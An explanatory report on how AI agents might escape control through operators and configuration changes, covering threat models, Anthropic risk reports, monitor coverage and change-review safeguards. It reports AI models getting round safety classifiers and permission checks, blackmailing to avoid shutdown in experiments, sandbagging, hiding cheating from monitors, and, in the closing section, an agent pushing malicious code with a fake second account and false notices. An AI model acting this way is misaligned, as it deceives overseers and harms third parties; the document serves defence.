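# AI escape through human operators and configuration changes: public analyses and safeguards

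## What escape means when an AI works through people

An AI escapes when it runs, or affects systems, outside the limits its operators set, whether or not it leaves their computers. Operators are the people who run or maintain the systems an AI works on, or who approve changes to them. Some of the literature is about programs breaking out of locked machines. Other work starts from the fact that AI developers use their own models to help build and run the systems that hold those models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company's internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the models' own files, and that these models are taking on jobs such as code review and security monitoring. An AI in that position may not need to break anything to escape,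 because an engineer may loosen a limit on its recommendation, approve a change it wrote, or have already given it permission to change the limit.

### What holds an AI in place

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers stored in files. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough hardware can run the model. An agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files, as well as answering in text. An agent's parts are usually on different machines. A description in *But have the weights left the server* (2026), a debate on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a server that holds the weights and computes the model's replies, one that keeps track of the task and passes along the model's chosen actions, and one that runs the agent's commands. Only the first needs the weights.

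Several kinds of limits surround the agent. A sandbox is an enclosed environment where a program can run without reaching anything else. A firewall passes or blocks network traffic according to a list of rules. A permission allows an account to read, change or run a particular thing. All of these depend on configuration, the settings that determine what a system may do, including firewall rules, permissions and software versions. Configuration is mostly text, and engineers edit it constantly as part of their normal work. How well a sandbox contains the agent therefore depends on its current settings, which may differ from last month's.

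In a well-run organisation, an edit of this kind goes through a fixed sequence. Someone proposes the change, typically by showing the old lines next to the new ones and giving a reason. Under change review, it takes effect only after someone other than its author has examined and approved it. In staged testing, engineers then release the change to a small part of the system and widen the release only if set checks pass. If a check fails, they perform a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version or setting. If nobody can vouch for the earlier version either, they have to rebuild from a known-good state, a version whose origin and contents someone has checked. An AI can take part at any point, for example by writing the change, explaining it to the reviewer, running the tests or interpreting their results.

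### Three things called escape

The most familiar meaning is that the weights leave. Self-exfiltration is an AI causing its own weights to be copied to computers its developer does not control. Jan Leike, in his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, offered a test of control in September 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. On this test you control a model so long as you are able to shut it down, limit who uses it, relocate it to other machines and erase it. His shorthand for the near future was to ask whether the model is running on your servers. Once it is on someone else's, the developer can only contact whoever runs them, and that person may not answer. Leike thought such a loss was probably irreversible, because copies are easy to make and very hard to find. (Usage varies a little. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, apply "self-exfiltration" to an AI that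 leaks its own source code, but the code without the weights does not give anyone the model.)

Copies of an AI can also run on its developer's own computers without the developer's knowledge or permission, which is called a rogue internal deployment. The term comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024), which defines a rogue deployment as one where the developer's safety measures are absent, and calls it internal when it happens in the developer's own datacentre. Leike's shorthand is misleading here because the model is still on the right servers. His full test works better because it depends on what the developer can actually do to the model, and a developer cannot take down a copy it does not know about.

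Finally, an AI can stay where its developer put it, with no new copy and no transfer of files, while the limits on it change. A permission becomes broader, the firewall gains an exception, or a monitoring tool stops recording some class of action. This is the least dramatic of the three and the easiest to mistake for routine maintenance, which produces the same kinds of edit. Existing law already covers it, at least in outline. As Delaney and colleagues point out, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced AI models, require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. These include risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", which a model can do without moving. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is narrower. It names exfiltration and sabotage by models, and a loosened firewall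 rule would fit only a broad reading of "sabotage".

These three outcomes can overlap. If a change strips the monitoring from an authorised deployment, that deployment arguably becomes a rogue one under Redwood Research's definition, even though nobody started a second copy. An altered limit can also be a step towards either of the other outcomes. The distinction is still useful because defenders look for each outcome in a different place. Weights that leave show up, if at all, as outbound data. Unauthorised copies use computing power that nobody ordered. Altered limits appear as a difference between the configuration in force and the approved one, and restoring the approved one may fully fix the problem if the AI has not yet used its extra freedom.

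News coverage in 2026 added another use of the word. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* uses "escape" for agents that got out of sealed test environments. These agents escaped in the general sense because they affected systems beyond their limits, but an agent can leave a sandbox while its weights stay where they are. In the LessWrong debate, one writer demanded that OpenAI show that no copy of its model was running elsewhere. Others replied that this was unlikely, because the machine holding the weights is normally separate from the one where commands run, and much better guarded. That is how companies usually build these systems, but it isn't evidence of what happened in this case, so the writer was right to keep asking for evidence.

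### The direct route and the route through a person

Suppose an agent is repairing a nightly job that fails because a firewall rule blocks a download. If the agent has permission to edit the rule, it could add an exception directly. It could also act indirectly, by reporting that the rule is the cause and recommending an exception, which an engineer then adds. The firewall ends up in the same state either way.

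In a very common arrangement, the agent writes the change and a person approves it. This belongs with the indirect route, because the change needs the person's authority to take effect, though it seems to fall between the two routes.

Taking permissions away from an agent stops it from altering a rule directly, but it can still get an engineer to make the change using their own permissions. If the agent alters the rule itself, the log shows its account making the change, but if it works through an engineer, the log may show only an employee acting within their normal authority. Unless someone wrote down where the idea came from, an investigator six months later will not find the AI's involvement in that log.

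On the indirect route, a person can still refuse the AI's request. How much protection this provides depends on the conditions under which people review requests. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect fatigue and rubber-stamping to become a systemic risk as agents multiply the number of requests.

Neither route requires the AI to deceive anyone. In the example, the diagnosis may be correct and the exception may be the right repair. But somebody had a reason for the rule, and a person focused on fixing a broken job may never ask what it was. A defender therefore cannot review only the dishonest changes, because an edit looks the same and gives the AI the same access whether or not the AI was honest.

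### Reasoning as security staff do about an intruder

Security teams commonly plan by assuming that an intruder is already inside and asking how far that intruder could get. Gekker and colleagues propose doing the same for AI by working out in advance what could happen if an advanced system attacked the infrastructure that hosts it. The experts they consulted ranked this fifth among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security, but not among the ten most important. Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell related services, as the paper discloses. Four categories from ordinary security practice also apply to AI.

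| Category | What it covers when the intruder is an AI | The defender's question |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The machines, files, tools and people it can reach | What can it touch, and who acts on what it writes? |
| Privileges | What it may do there, alone or with someone's approval | Which of its own limits could it change, and who would have to agree? |
| Persistence | Access or influence that survives a restart, a reset or an attempted clean-up | If we stopped it now, what would remain? |
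| Aim | The end its actions serve, whether assigned, mistaken or hostile | What would we see if it were pursuing something other than its task? |

People belong in the access row because an agent can gain access indirectly, through them. If three administrators follow an agent's advice, the agent has, in effect, some of their access.

Persistence means that access outlasts the activity that led to it. It differs from perseverance, such as retrying a failing command for six hours. An account that an agent created is persistent if it still works after the agent has stopped. A firewall exception that an engineer approved in good faith can also persist long after the task that prompted it.

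Aim is the hardest of the four to observe, but defenders can act on the other three without first determining it. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center commentary on a July 2026 incident, recommends isolation, short-lived credentials and least privilege (giving each account only the permissions its task needs). Security staff would recommend the same measures against a human intruder.

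Delaney and colleagues divide the same subject into means, motive and opportunity. Motive corresponds roughly to aim, and opportunity to access and privileges. Means is what the AI is capable of, which the intruder's categories leave out. A risk report describes an AI's opportunity at the time of writing, but an AI that later changes its own permissions, or gets them changed, also changes its opportunity. The two American state laws call for reports every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A permission can change in an afternoon, so a report's description of safeguards is good evidence only while the configuration behind them stays the same.

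An agent differs from an intruder in that the developer gave it access and wants it to keep working. The danger is therefore an insider risk, meaning a risk from someone or something that already has authorised access, and the European code of practice lists exfiltration and sabotage by models under insider threats. But the usual controls on insiders also fit agents badly. Gekker and colleagues observe that systems for managing identity and access are designed for people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits, whereas an agent may exist for an hour and work across several organisations.

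### From the AI box to self-exfiltration

Writers on AI worried that an AI could escape by persuading people long before AI agents existed. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a page about a proposal he often encountered, to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. He argued that an AI much more intelligent than people would persuade its keepers to release it. When others said they could not imagine being persuaded, he offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay them if he failed. He ran two such tests that year, with 10 and 20 dollars at stake, and both people playing the gatekeeper let him out. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* reports that he lost two of three later tests, which had stakes of up to 5,000 dollars.

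Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because he did not want people to read a transcript and conclude that they would have held out, as he explained in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a July 2002 mailing-list message. His concern about overconfidence is fair, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from examining why the gatekeepers gave in. Five games with one man playing the AI could not support strong conclusions even with transcripts, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

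The rules of Yudkowsky's test are more instructive than the score. One gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and may not consult friends during the test. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it knowingly and voluntarily. It does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint from it, or grants it a restricted internet connection that a real AI could obviously exploit. The test therefore excluded the usual indirect route, in which a person accepts something useful and the limits loosen as a side effect. Yudkowsky recognized this gap and listed variants for others to try, including a committee of gatekeepers and a version the AI could win by getting a "Trojan Horse gift" accepted. Change review resembles the committee variant, for which his page gives no results.

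In a later post, *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky quotes a sceptical reader who remarked that he could simply type "No" every few minutes for two hours. He could do that in the game, but an operator whose job is to use the AI's output can't keep refusing without giving up use of the AI.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", which does not act in the world except by answering questions. They concluded that even this restrained design presents considerable difficulties of control. By design, an oracle can change the world only through people who read its answers and act on them.

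Leike's 2023 post, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, moved the question from imagined superintelligence to the staff and servers of existing companies. He named at least three ways a model could get its weights out: persuading an employee to help, deceiving an employee through social engineering, and exploiting security flaws in the infrastructure. Because two of these depend on an employee, he concluded that companies should measure how well a model can persuade their real engineers as well as how well it can find bugs in the software guarding their real servers. The number of employees with direct access to the weights mattered for the same reason. But every one he listed ends with the weights leaving the company, so the list doesn't cover an engineer who widens a permission to get a job finished.

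Leike judged the best models of the time "still pretty bad" at the dangerous tasks researchers were starting to measure, but that has changed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that frontier agents have already attempted self-exfiltration and self-replication in controlled evaluations, though it adds that current systems may not yet have any lasting motivation to replicate. It also notes that a frontier model acting on its own would have to get its weights out or recreate them, and might then need specialised infrastructure and a lot of hardware to run. An AI that stays on its developer's machines but gains wider permissions doesn't face these obstacles, because the developer is already running it.

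## Deciding what to assume about the AI

An organisation can't decide how strict its checks should be until it knows what they have to stop. Security staff write this down in a threat model, which describes what an adversary can reach, what it can do and what it might want. For an AI, the threat model also has to describe how people use it, because the risk depends partly on how closely they review its work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assesses its own risks in a series of reports. In the *Risk Report* of February 2026, it says serious harm is very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people stay heavily involved in reviewing their work. It considers such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely handle major technical work with as little oversight as a senior engineer gets, though this also depends on the models' goals and on the monitoring.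 A team can gradually go from close review to hardly any while using the same AI, so someone has to reread the threat model when working habits change as well as when a new AI arrives.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's February threat model is about sabotage, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation exploits, manipulates or tampers with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It names eight pathways:

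1. Holding back effort across safety research (the field calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging").
2. Undermining particular pieces of safety research.
3. Leaving hidden weaknesses in code that a later, misaligned model could use. A misaligned model is one that acts in ways its developer would object to.
4. Corrupting the data that will train later models.
5. Self-exfiltration, followed by operating independently.
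6. A rogue internal deployment that persists.
7. Sabotaging research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. Sabotaging decisions inside major governments.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, used only the first six because few outside customers had that model. The full list was used again in August.

The list of eight pathways includes self-exfiltration and rogue deployment, but it has no separate pathway for an AI that stays in place while its limits loosen. That case does fit the general definition, and Anthropic monitors for it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the monitors search for actions that weaken the company's security or make an agent harder to observe. But a team that used the eight headings as a checklist would miss the most ordinary case, in which someone widens a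 permission and it is never narrowed again.

The scope has also narrowed since February, when Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. The April update excludes "honest mistakes" but still includes harm that is a side effect of a misaligned action. In August, Mowshowitz objected to the same exclusion, noting that most of the damage in that summer's incident at OpenAI was incidental. The February scope is more useful for protecting a configuration, because well-intentioned edits need review too.

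To estimate risk, Anthropic reasons that a model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed, and it assesses the two separately. Delaney and colleagues' division into means, motive and opportunity fits inside this: motive bears on the attempt, means and opportunity mostly on success. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August is more formal, with eight numbered claims. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is

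p × h × u

where p is the probability that it occurs, h is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic adds this up for misalignment it already knows about, for severe unknown misalignment that shows across a broad range of situations, and for severe unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity and doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also questions the comfort Anthropic takes from misalignment being confined to particular situations, because one such situation might be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

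### How far an AI resembles a human insider

An AI agent is most like a human insider in its access, which the organisation grants to both. An agent can also know the organisation well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes CoBench, a test that measures something close to this. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The test leaves out problems that an earlier model solved reliably. In August, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an internal system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its research staff would score at least 85%. Both models are well below that, but they can work out a good deal about how the company's systems fail.

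The comparison with a human engineer is weaker when it comes to trust. Colleagues come to trust an engineer over years, partly for competence and partly for how the engineer behaves when something goes wrong. An agent can earn the same deference in weeks by being useful, even though usefulness is evidence only of competence.

An organisation that accepts the comparison should check whether its existing security covers insiders. Anthropic's (2026) change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, records a May 2025 amendment that excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard protecting its most capable models at the time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security practitioner's reading, finds that they were still out of scope over a year later. This standard therefore doesn't promise to stop an AI that is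 assumed to be a capable insider.

An AI agent lacks several things that make human insiders manageable. Employers vet people before granting access and then rely heavily on deterrence, because an employee can lose a career or go to prison. An agent has no career or freedom to lose, and it has no debts or grievances for a manager to notice. It works much faster than a person, so a review process that can handle six proposed changes a day may face six hundred. It also runs as many copies. A rule that two people must approve a change works because two people rarely share a motive or make the same mistake at the same time. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so the second copy's approval adds much less than a second person's would.

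Some differences between models and human staff favour the defender. A developer can put a model through thousands of trial situations before giving it any access, record everything it writes, and correct a fault in all its copies at once. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each test conversation for signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. Scores reached the threshold in 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Until someone measures that,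 a clean record in testing deserves less weight than the number of tests would suggest.

### Access, and advice that people trust

The argument for treating an AI as a possible insider threat has four premises: it has access to systems or gives advice that people trust, it is capable enough to cause harm, it might act against its operators' wishes, and existing checks might not catch it. If any of these is clearly false in an organisation, the case for strict controls there is much weaker.

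The AI's access is the easiest thing to establish. By February 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, in some settings without a human operator. By August, it was using Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and agentic work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

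Withholding dangerous permissions is worthwhile, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no permission to manage access controls. But Anthropic adds that the model still had the opportunity to take most of the actions in its pathways, and that limited permissions alone could not rule out any of them. An AI without those permissions could also still act through an engineer. Withholding permissions is enough where the AI is peripheral, for example if a model only drafts marketing copy and no administrator acts on what it writes.

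### Ability

Anthropic's August argument relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The company tests this partly with LinuxArena, which measures how often a model gets a covert side task past a monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. The older Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, against the weaker monitor used then. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at undermining the oversight in place at its launch. That is the right comparison for judging present risk, but it means safety depends on monitors improving as fast as models do.

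An AI's unreliability can be a hazard when it works through people, even though a sceptic can also argue that it would probably make the AI a poor conspirator. Anthropic's staff find that Mythos 5.1 often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. An agent with these habits might confidently blame a firewall rule without having checked, and a busy engineer who finds the diagnosis plausible may open the firewall unnecessarily. The agent may not need any covert skill for this to happen.

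### Willingness, accidents and assigned tasks

The best objection to the whole argument is that the incidents of 2026 were industrial accidents. On this view, people misconfigured powerful equipment, the equipment did what its task required, and the remedy is better engineering practice, with no need to describe an AI as acting against anyone's wishes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to it. Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found cases where the model worked around safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests or replies) or broken permission checks, and very rare cases where it launched further agents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored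 completions (individual pieces of model output). Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue an independent goal, and found no long-running strategic deception.

A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached a real system, but not what it did there. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, yet Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

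Evidence that models act for their own survival comes from staged experiments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, cite earlier simulations in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and add new ones in which agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers built these situations to find failures, so the results show that such conduct is possible but provide little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary work.

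Even an agent that wants only to finish its task will push against its limits, because they can stop it from finishing. An agent repairing a nightly job has a reason to get a firewall exception, and an agent with a deadline has a reason to skip a slow approval. Anyone else who finds the exception can use it, whatever the agent's motive was. At a rate of 0.01% of completions, a company whose agents produce ten million completions a month could see up to a thousand workarounds a month.

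A task-driven agent also sometimes hides what it is doing. Some of the Mythos 5.1 workarounds involved overstating what the user had authorised, and Anthropic saw "active obfuscation in rare cases" from earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In an experiment that Mowshowitz recounts, researchers took an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it to maximise its score in each task, by illegitimate means if necessary. When they told it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override its monitor, because the monitor stood between it and its score. The model still looked fairly well behaved in situations with nothing like a score or a grader. The researchers had deliberately corrupted this model, so the experiment doesn't measure how products on sale behave, but it does show that an AI can interfere with oversight without having ambitions of its own.

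The same controls on changes therefore suit both kinds of agent. Motive matters more once something has gone wrong. After an accident, investigators can reasonably use the agent's own account as a lead and expect the trouble to end with the task. If they suspect the agent has a lasting aim, they can't rely on its account or assume the trouble will stop when the task does.

### Gaps in the checks

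Anthropic responds to the worry about missed behaviour by arguing that serious harm would take many attempts and that monitoring would catch at least one. Mowshowitz is unpersuaded, partly because Anthropic overlooked the misconfigured evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts.

The strength of Anthropic's reply depends on how much of the traffic its monitors examine. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor reads all the extended reasoning from common agent software. Another, which sees both the instructions and the output, covers 25% of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If a monitor picks actions at random and recognises every bad one it examines, the chance of catching at least one of n bad actions is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the share it examines. For ten bad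 actions, that chance is 94% at 25% coverage and about 2% at 0.2% coverage, where it would take roughly 1,150 bad actions to reach 90%. Actual coverage is better than the lowest rate implies because the monitors overlap, but real monitors also miss some of the bad actions they examine. Anthropic's argument is fairly good for a long campaign on a heavily monitored surface, but weak for a single widened permission, which gives the monitors only one chance to notice it.

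Two incidents in the August report show checks failing for mundane reasons. In one, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led it to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The damage alerted people. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company now has controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all staff or all use of sensitive clusters.

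In the other incident, the AI did not misbehave. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges from the contractors who rate Claude's answers ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of what they would have flagged. A later review of stored transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse. The lesson for anyone approving configuration changes is to check whether each setting removes both a safeguard and the record that would show it was missing.

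A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring with permission and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Mowshowitz notes that none was as severe as those the company already knew about, and came to see this as a sign of how serious the known ones were.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic sums up its view of misalignment risk in a short verbal rating. The first of these ratings appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

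| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those deployed as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, then Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
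| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic (2026) corrected the June entry. It changed "low" to "very low" in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which reports the model's tests, to match the body of the text.

Anthropic says it raised the rating in August because recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK institute's test when it published. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. The assessment of Mythos 5.2 did too, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026 in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

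Mowshowitz thinks the overall risk could not be "very low", because one of the eight claims puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. That seems right, at least if the terms mean the same thing throughout, though he notes that they have no strict definitions. He leans toward "medium".

Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. On those terms, they could test the reasoning but couldn't confirm that the monitors work as described.

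Operators outside Anthropic should be careful about borrowing the rating. It concerns catastrophic harm, so a firewall exception that nobody exploited barely affects it. It also assumes Anthropic's own safeguards, so the developer's "low" no longer applies to a company that runs the same model with less monitoring and therefore has a larger u in the formula.

### A written assumption and a register of changes

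For a software company whose agents write much of its code, the statement might read as follows:

> The agent can read all our code and propose changes to it, and our engineers accept most of what it recommends. We assume it can do any routine administrative task. We also assume that when a limit blocks its work, it will sometimes get round the limit, ask us to loosen it, or overstate what we have authorised. We have no evidence that it has lasting aims of its own, but we will not assume it has none when deciding on changes we cannot undo. We assume monitoring may miss a single action.

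Every sentence in it can be corrected. If engineers start rejecting half of the agent's recommendations, or monitoring improves, someone can edit the relevant sentence and see which controls depended on it.

The next step is to sort changes by what could go wrong. A simple register gives each change two scores. Spread is 1 if harm would stay within one system, 2 if it could reach the whole organisation, and 3 if it could go beyond. Reversal is 1 if restoring the old state undoes everything, 2 if some effects would remain, and 3 if the main harm is permanent or very costly to undo. The total sets the review:

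- **2:** one qualified person who did not write the change.
- **3 or 4:** the system's owner and a security reviewer, with staged testing and a written rollback plan.
- **5 or 6:** all of that, plus a named senior person with authority to refuse, evidence that the AI did not produce, and a fixed waiting period.

The five changes here are invented.

| Change | Who approves | Spread | Reversal | Total |
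|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule: for 24 hours, one build job may fetch public software from one internal server | The engineer responsible for that network | 1: one job | 1: closing the rule restores the old state | 2 |
| Access permission: a coding agent may approve software releases | Owner of the release system; security reviewer | 2: every machine that takes a release | 2: revoking it leaves earlier releases in place | 4 |
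| Software release: a new version of the program that runs agents on all company machines | Release manager; security reviewer | 2: the whole company | 2: rollback can't recover logs the new version failed to keep | 4 |
| Chip design: the final design of a processor for sale goes to the factory | Head of hardware; separate verification team; named executive | 3: every customer | 3: nobody can redesign a finished chip | 6 |
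| Model release: customers may use a new model on the company's servers | Named executive; heads of safety and security | 3: anyone affected by its use | 2: the company can end access but not undo past use | 5 |

Changes of the same type can score differently. If the firewall rule opened a path to the internet from a machine holding customer data, it would score 3 and 3, because nobody can recall data that has left. Publishing the new model's weights would raise the model release's score to 6.

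The access permission takes the scores of the worst change it would let its holder make, which here is a bad software release. Scored on its own, it would look harmless because an administrator can revoke it in a minute, and the changes that matter most for escape would get the register's lightest review.

The table has no column for how trustworthy the AI seems, because nobody can yet measure an AI's motives well enough to justify less scrutiny. The AI's role in a change does affect who may approve it. Another copy of the model that wrote the change does not count as the second reviewer, and neither does an engineer whose only reason for approving it is the model's explanation.

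Actual policies can be stricter about changes at the bottom of the scale. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans under which its security team would review all infrastructure changes, including small ones. Access to model weights would be temporary and need authorisation from several people. Having security review every small change protects against wrong scores, but it also adds to the fatigue that Gekker and colleagues expect when agents multiply the number of requests. A team that relies on scores should have someone from security rescore a sample of the changes scored 2 each month, because an author who wants quick approval has an incentive to call a change small.

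## Reviewing changes an AI proposes or argues for

A register of changes can set how many people must review a change, but it can't ensure that they review it properly. When the agent asks for a firewall exception for a failing nightly job, for example, someone has to decide whether to allow it. A sound review has five parts.

1. The author states a purpose narrow enough to compare the change with. "Fix the nightly job" would justify almost any exception. "Let the job fetch one package from one internal server" would not.
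2. The reviewer sees the exact difference between the configuration in force and the proposed one. A tool should compute this from the files themselves, because an agent's description of the difference may leave out a line.
3. The reviewer is someone who did not write the change. An engineer who asked an agent for a change and then steered it is partly its author, so a colleague should do the review.
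4. The reviewer obtains some evidence independently, perhaps by reading the job's log on the machine where it ran, or by asking the owner of the network why the rule exists. A passage of the log that the agent pasted into its proposal doesn't count, even if it is accurate.
5. Someone records the decision, including what the reviewer did not check.

For the nightly job, an invented record might look like this:

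This change lets the nightly report job fetch one package from the internal package server. A coding agent diagnosed the fault and wrote the change. Engineer A requested and edited it. Version 413 adds one rule to version 412. Reviewer B read the job's log and found the blocked address, and the network's owner confirmed that the blocking rule exists to keep this machine off the internet. Nobody checked whether other jobs on the same machine could use the exception. B approves version 413 only, for 24 hours.

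The line stating where a change came from matters most when an engineer makes the change on an agent's advice. Without it, a reviewer who trusts the engineer has no reason to ask whether anyone checked the agent's diagnosis.

### Separate duties and two approvals

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. One person writes a configuration change, another approves it, and a third person or an automated system puts it into effect. Ideally, none of them can edit the log. An engineer can undo this separation without meaning to by giving all three jobs to copies of the same AI model, since the screen still shows three separate steps. A team can check for this by recording who or what performs each step and counting copies of one model as a single participant.

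The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used catalogue of security controls. Under its control on configuration changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation decides which types of change need control, reviews each proposal while explicitly considering its effects on security and privacy, documents the decision, implements approved changes, and keeps the records for a set period. For systems where a failure would do moderate or high damage, NIST adds testing before a change becomes final, and a security and a privacy representative on the body that oversees changes. For systems where the damage would be high, it also adds an automated mechanism that blocks a change until the designated approvals arrive, because without one an engineer or AI agent can skip the review.

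*CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, on myctrl.tools, sets out NIST's version of two-person approval, in which selected changes can't happen unless two qualified people approve and implement them. Both must have the skill to judge whether the change correctly carries out what the organisation approved, which rules out the common shortcut of using whoever happens to be online as the second approver. Both are also accountable for the change, so neither can be an AI, since nobody can hold an AI to account. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

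An approval should also apply to only one exact version of a change. Otherwise, an agent can get a change approved, edit it again, and release a version that nobody has read. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes a control in which a system confirms the reviewer's identity and its link to the reviewed material before releasing information from one security domain to another. Cryptographic checksums, short strings computed from a file that change if the file is altered, can provide this link. The same method suits configuration changes. The system stops the release if its checksum differs from that of the version the reviewer approved.

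### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a harmful change past a reviewer outside the organisation that was running it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure how well models can attack computer systems. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run.

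Most of the 19 belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It found a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and apparently took it for part of the exercise. It then proposed a change that contained malicious code. The blogger Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers about a day and a half. A member of the public grew suspicious, tested the code in an isolated environment, and publicly warned against accepting it. The agent used the account that had proposed the change to deny that the code was malicious. It then used a second account, posing as a separate person, to report having reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent timed this endorsement so that the two accounts would not look coordinated. It then used the first account to thank the second for its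 "independent verification".

The maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, refused the change. The agent emailed the project's maintainers under invented names, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered returning under a new identity. It also left other agents a false notice, made to look like an automated message, that the change had already passed review and was waiting to be added.

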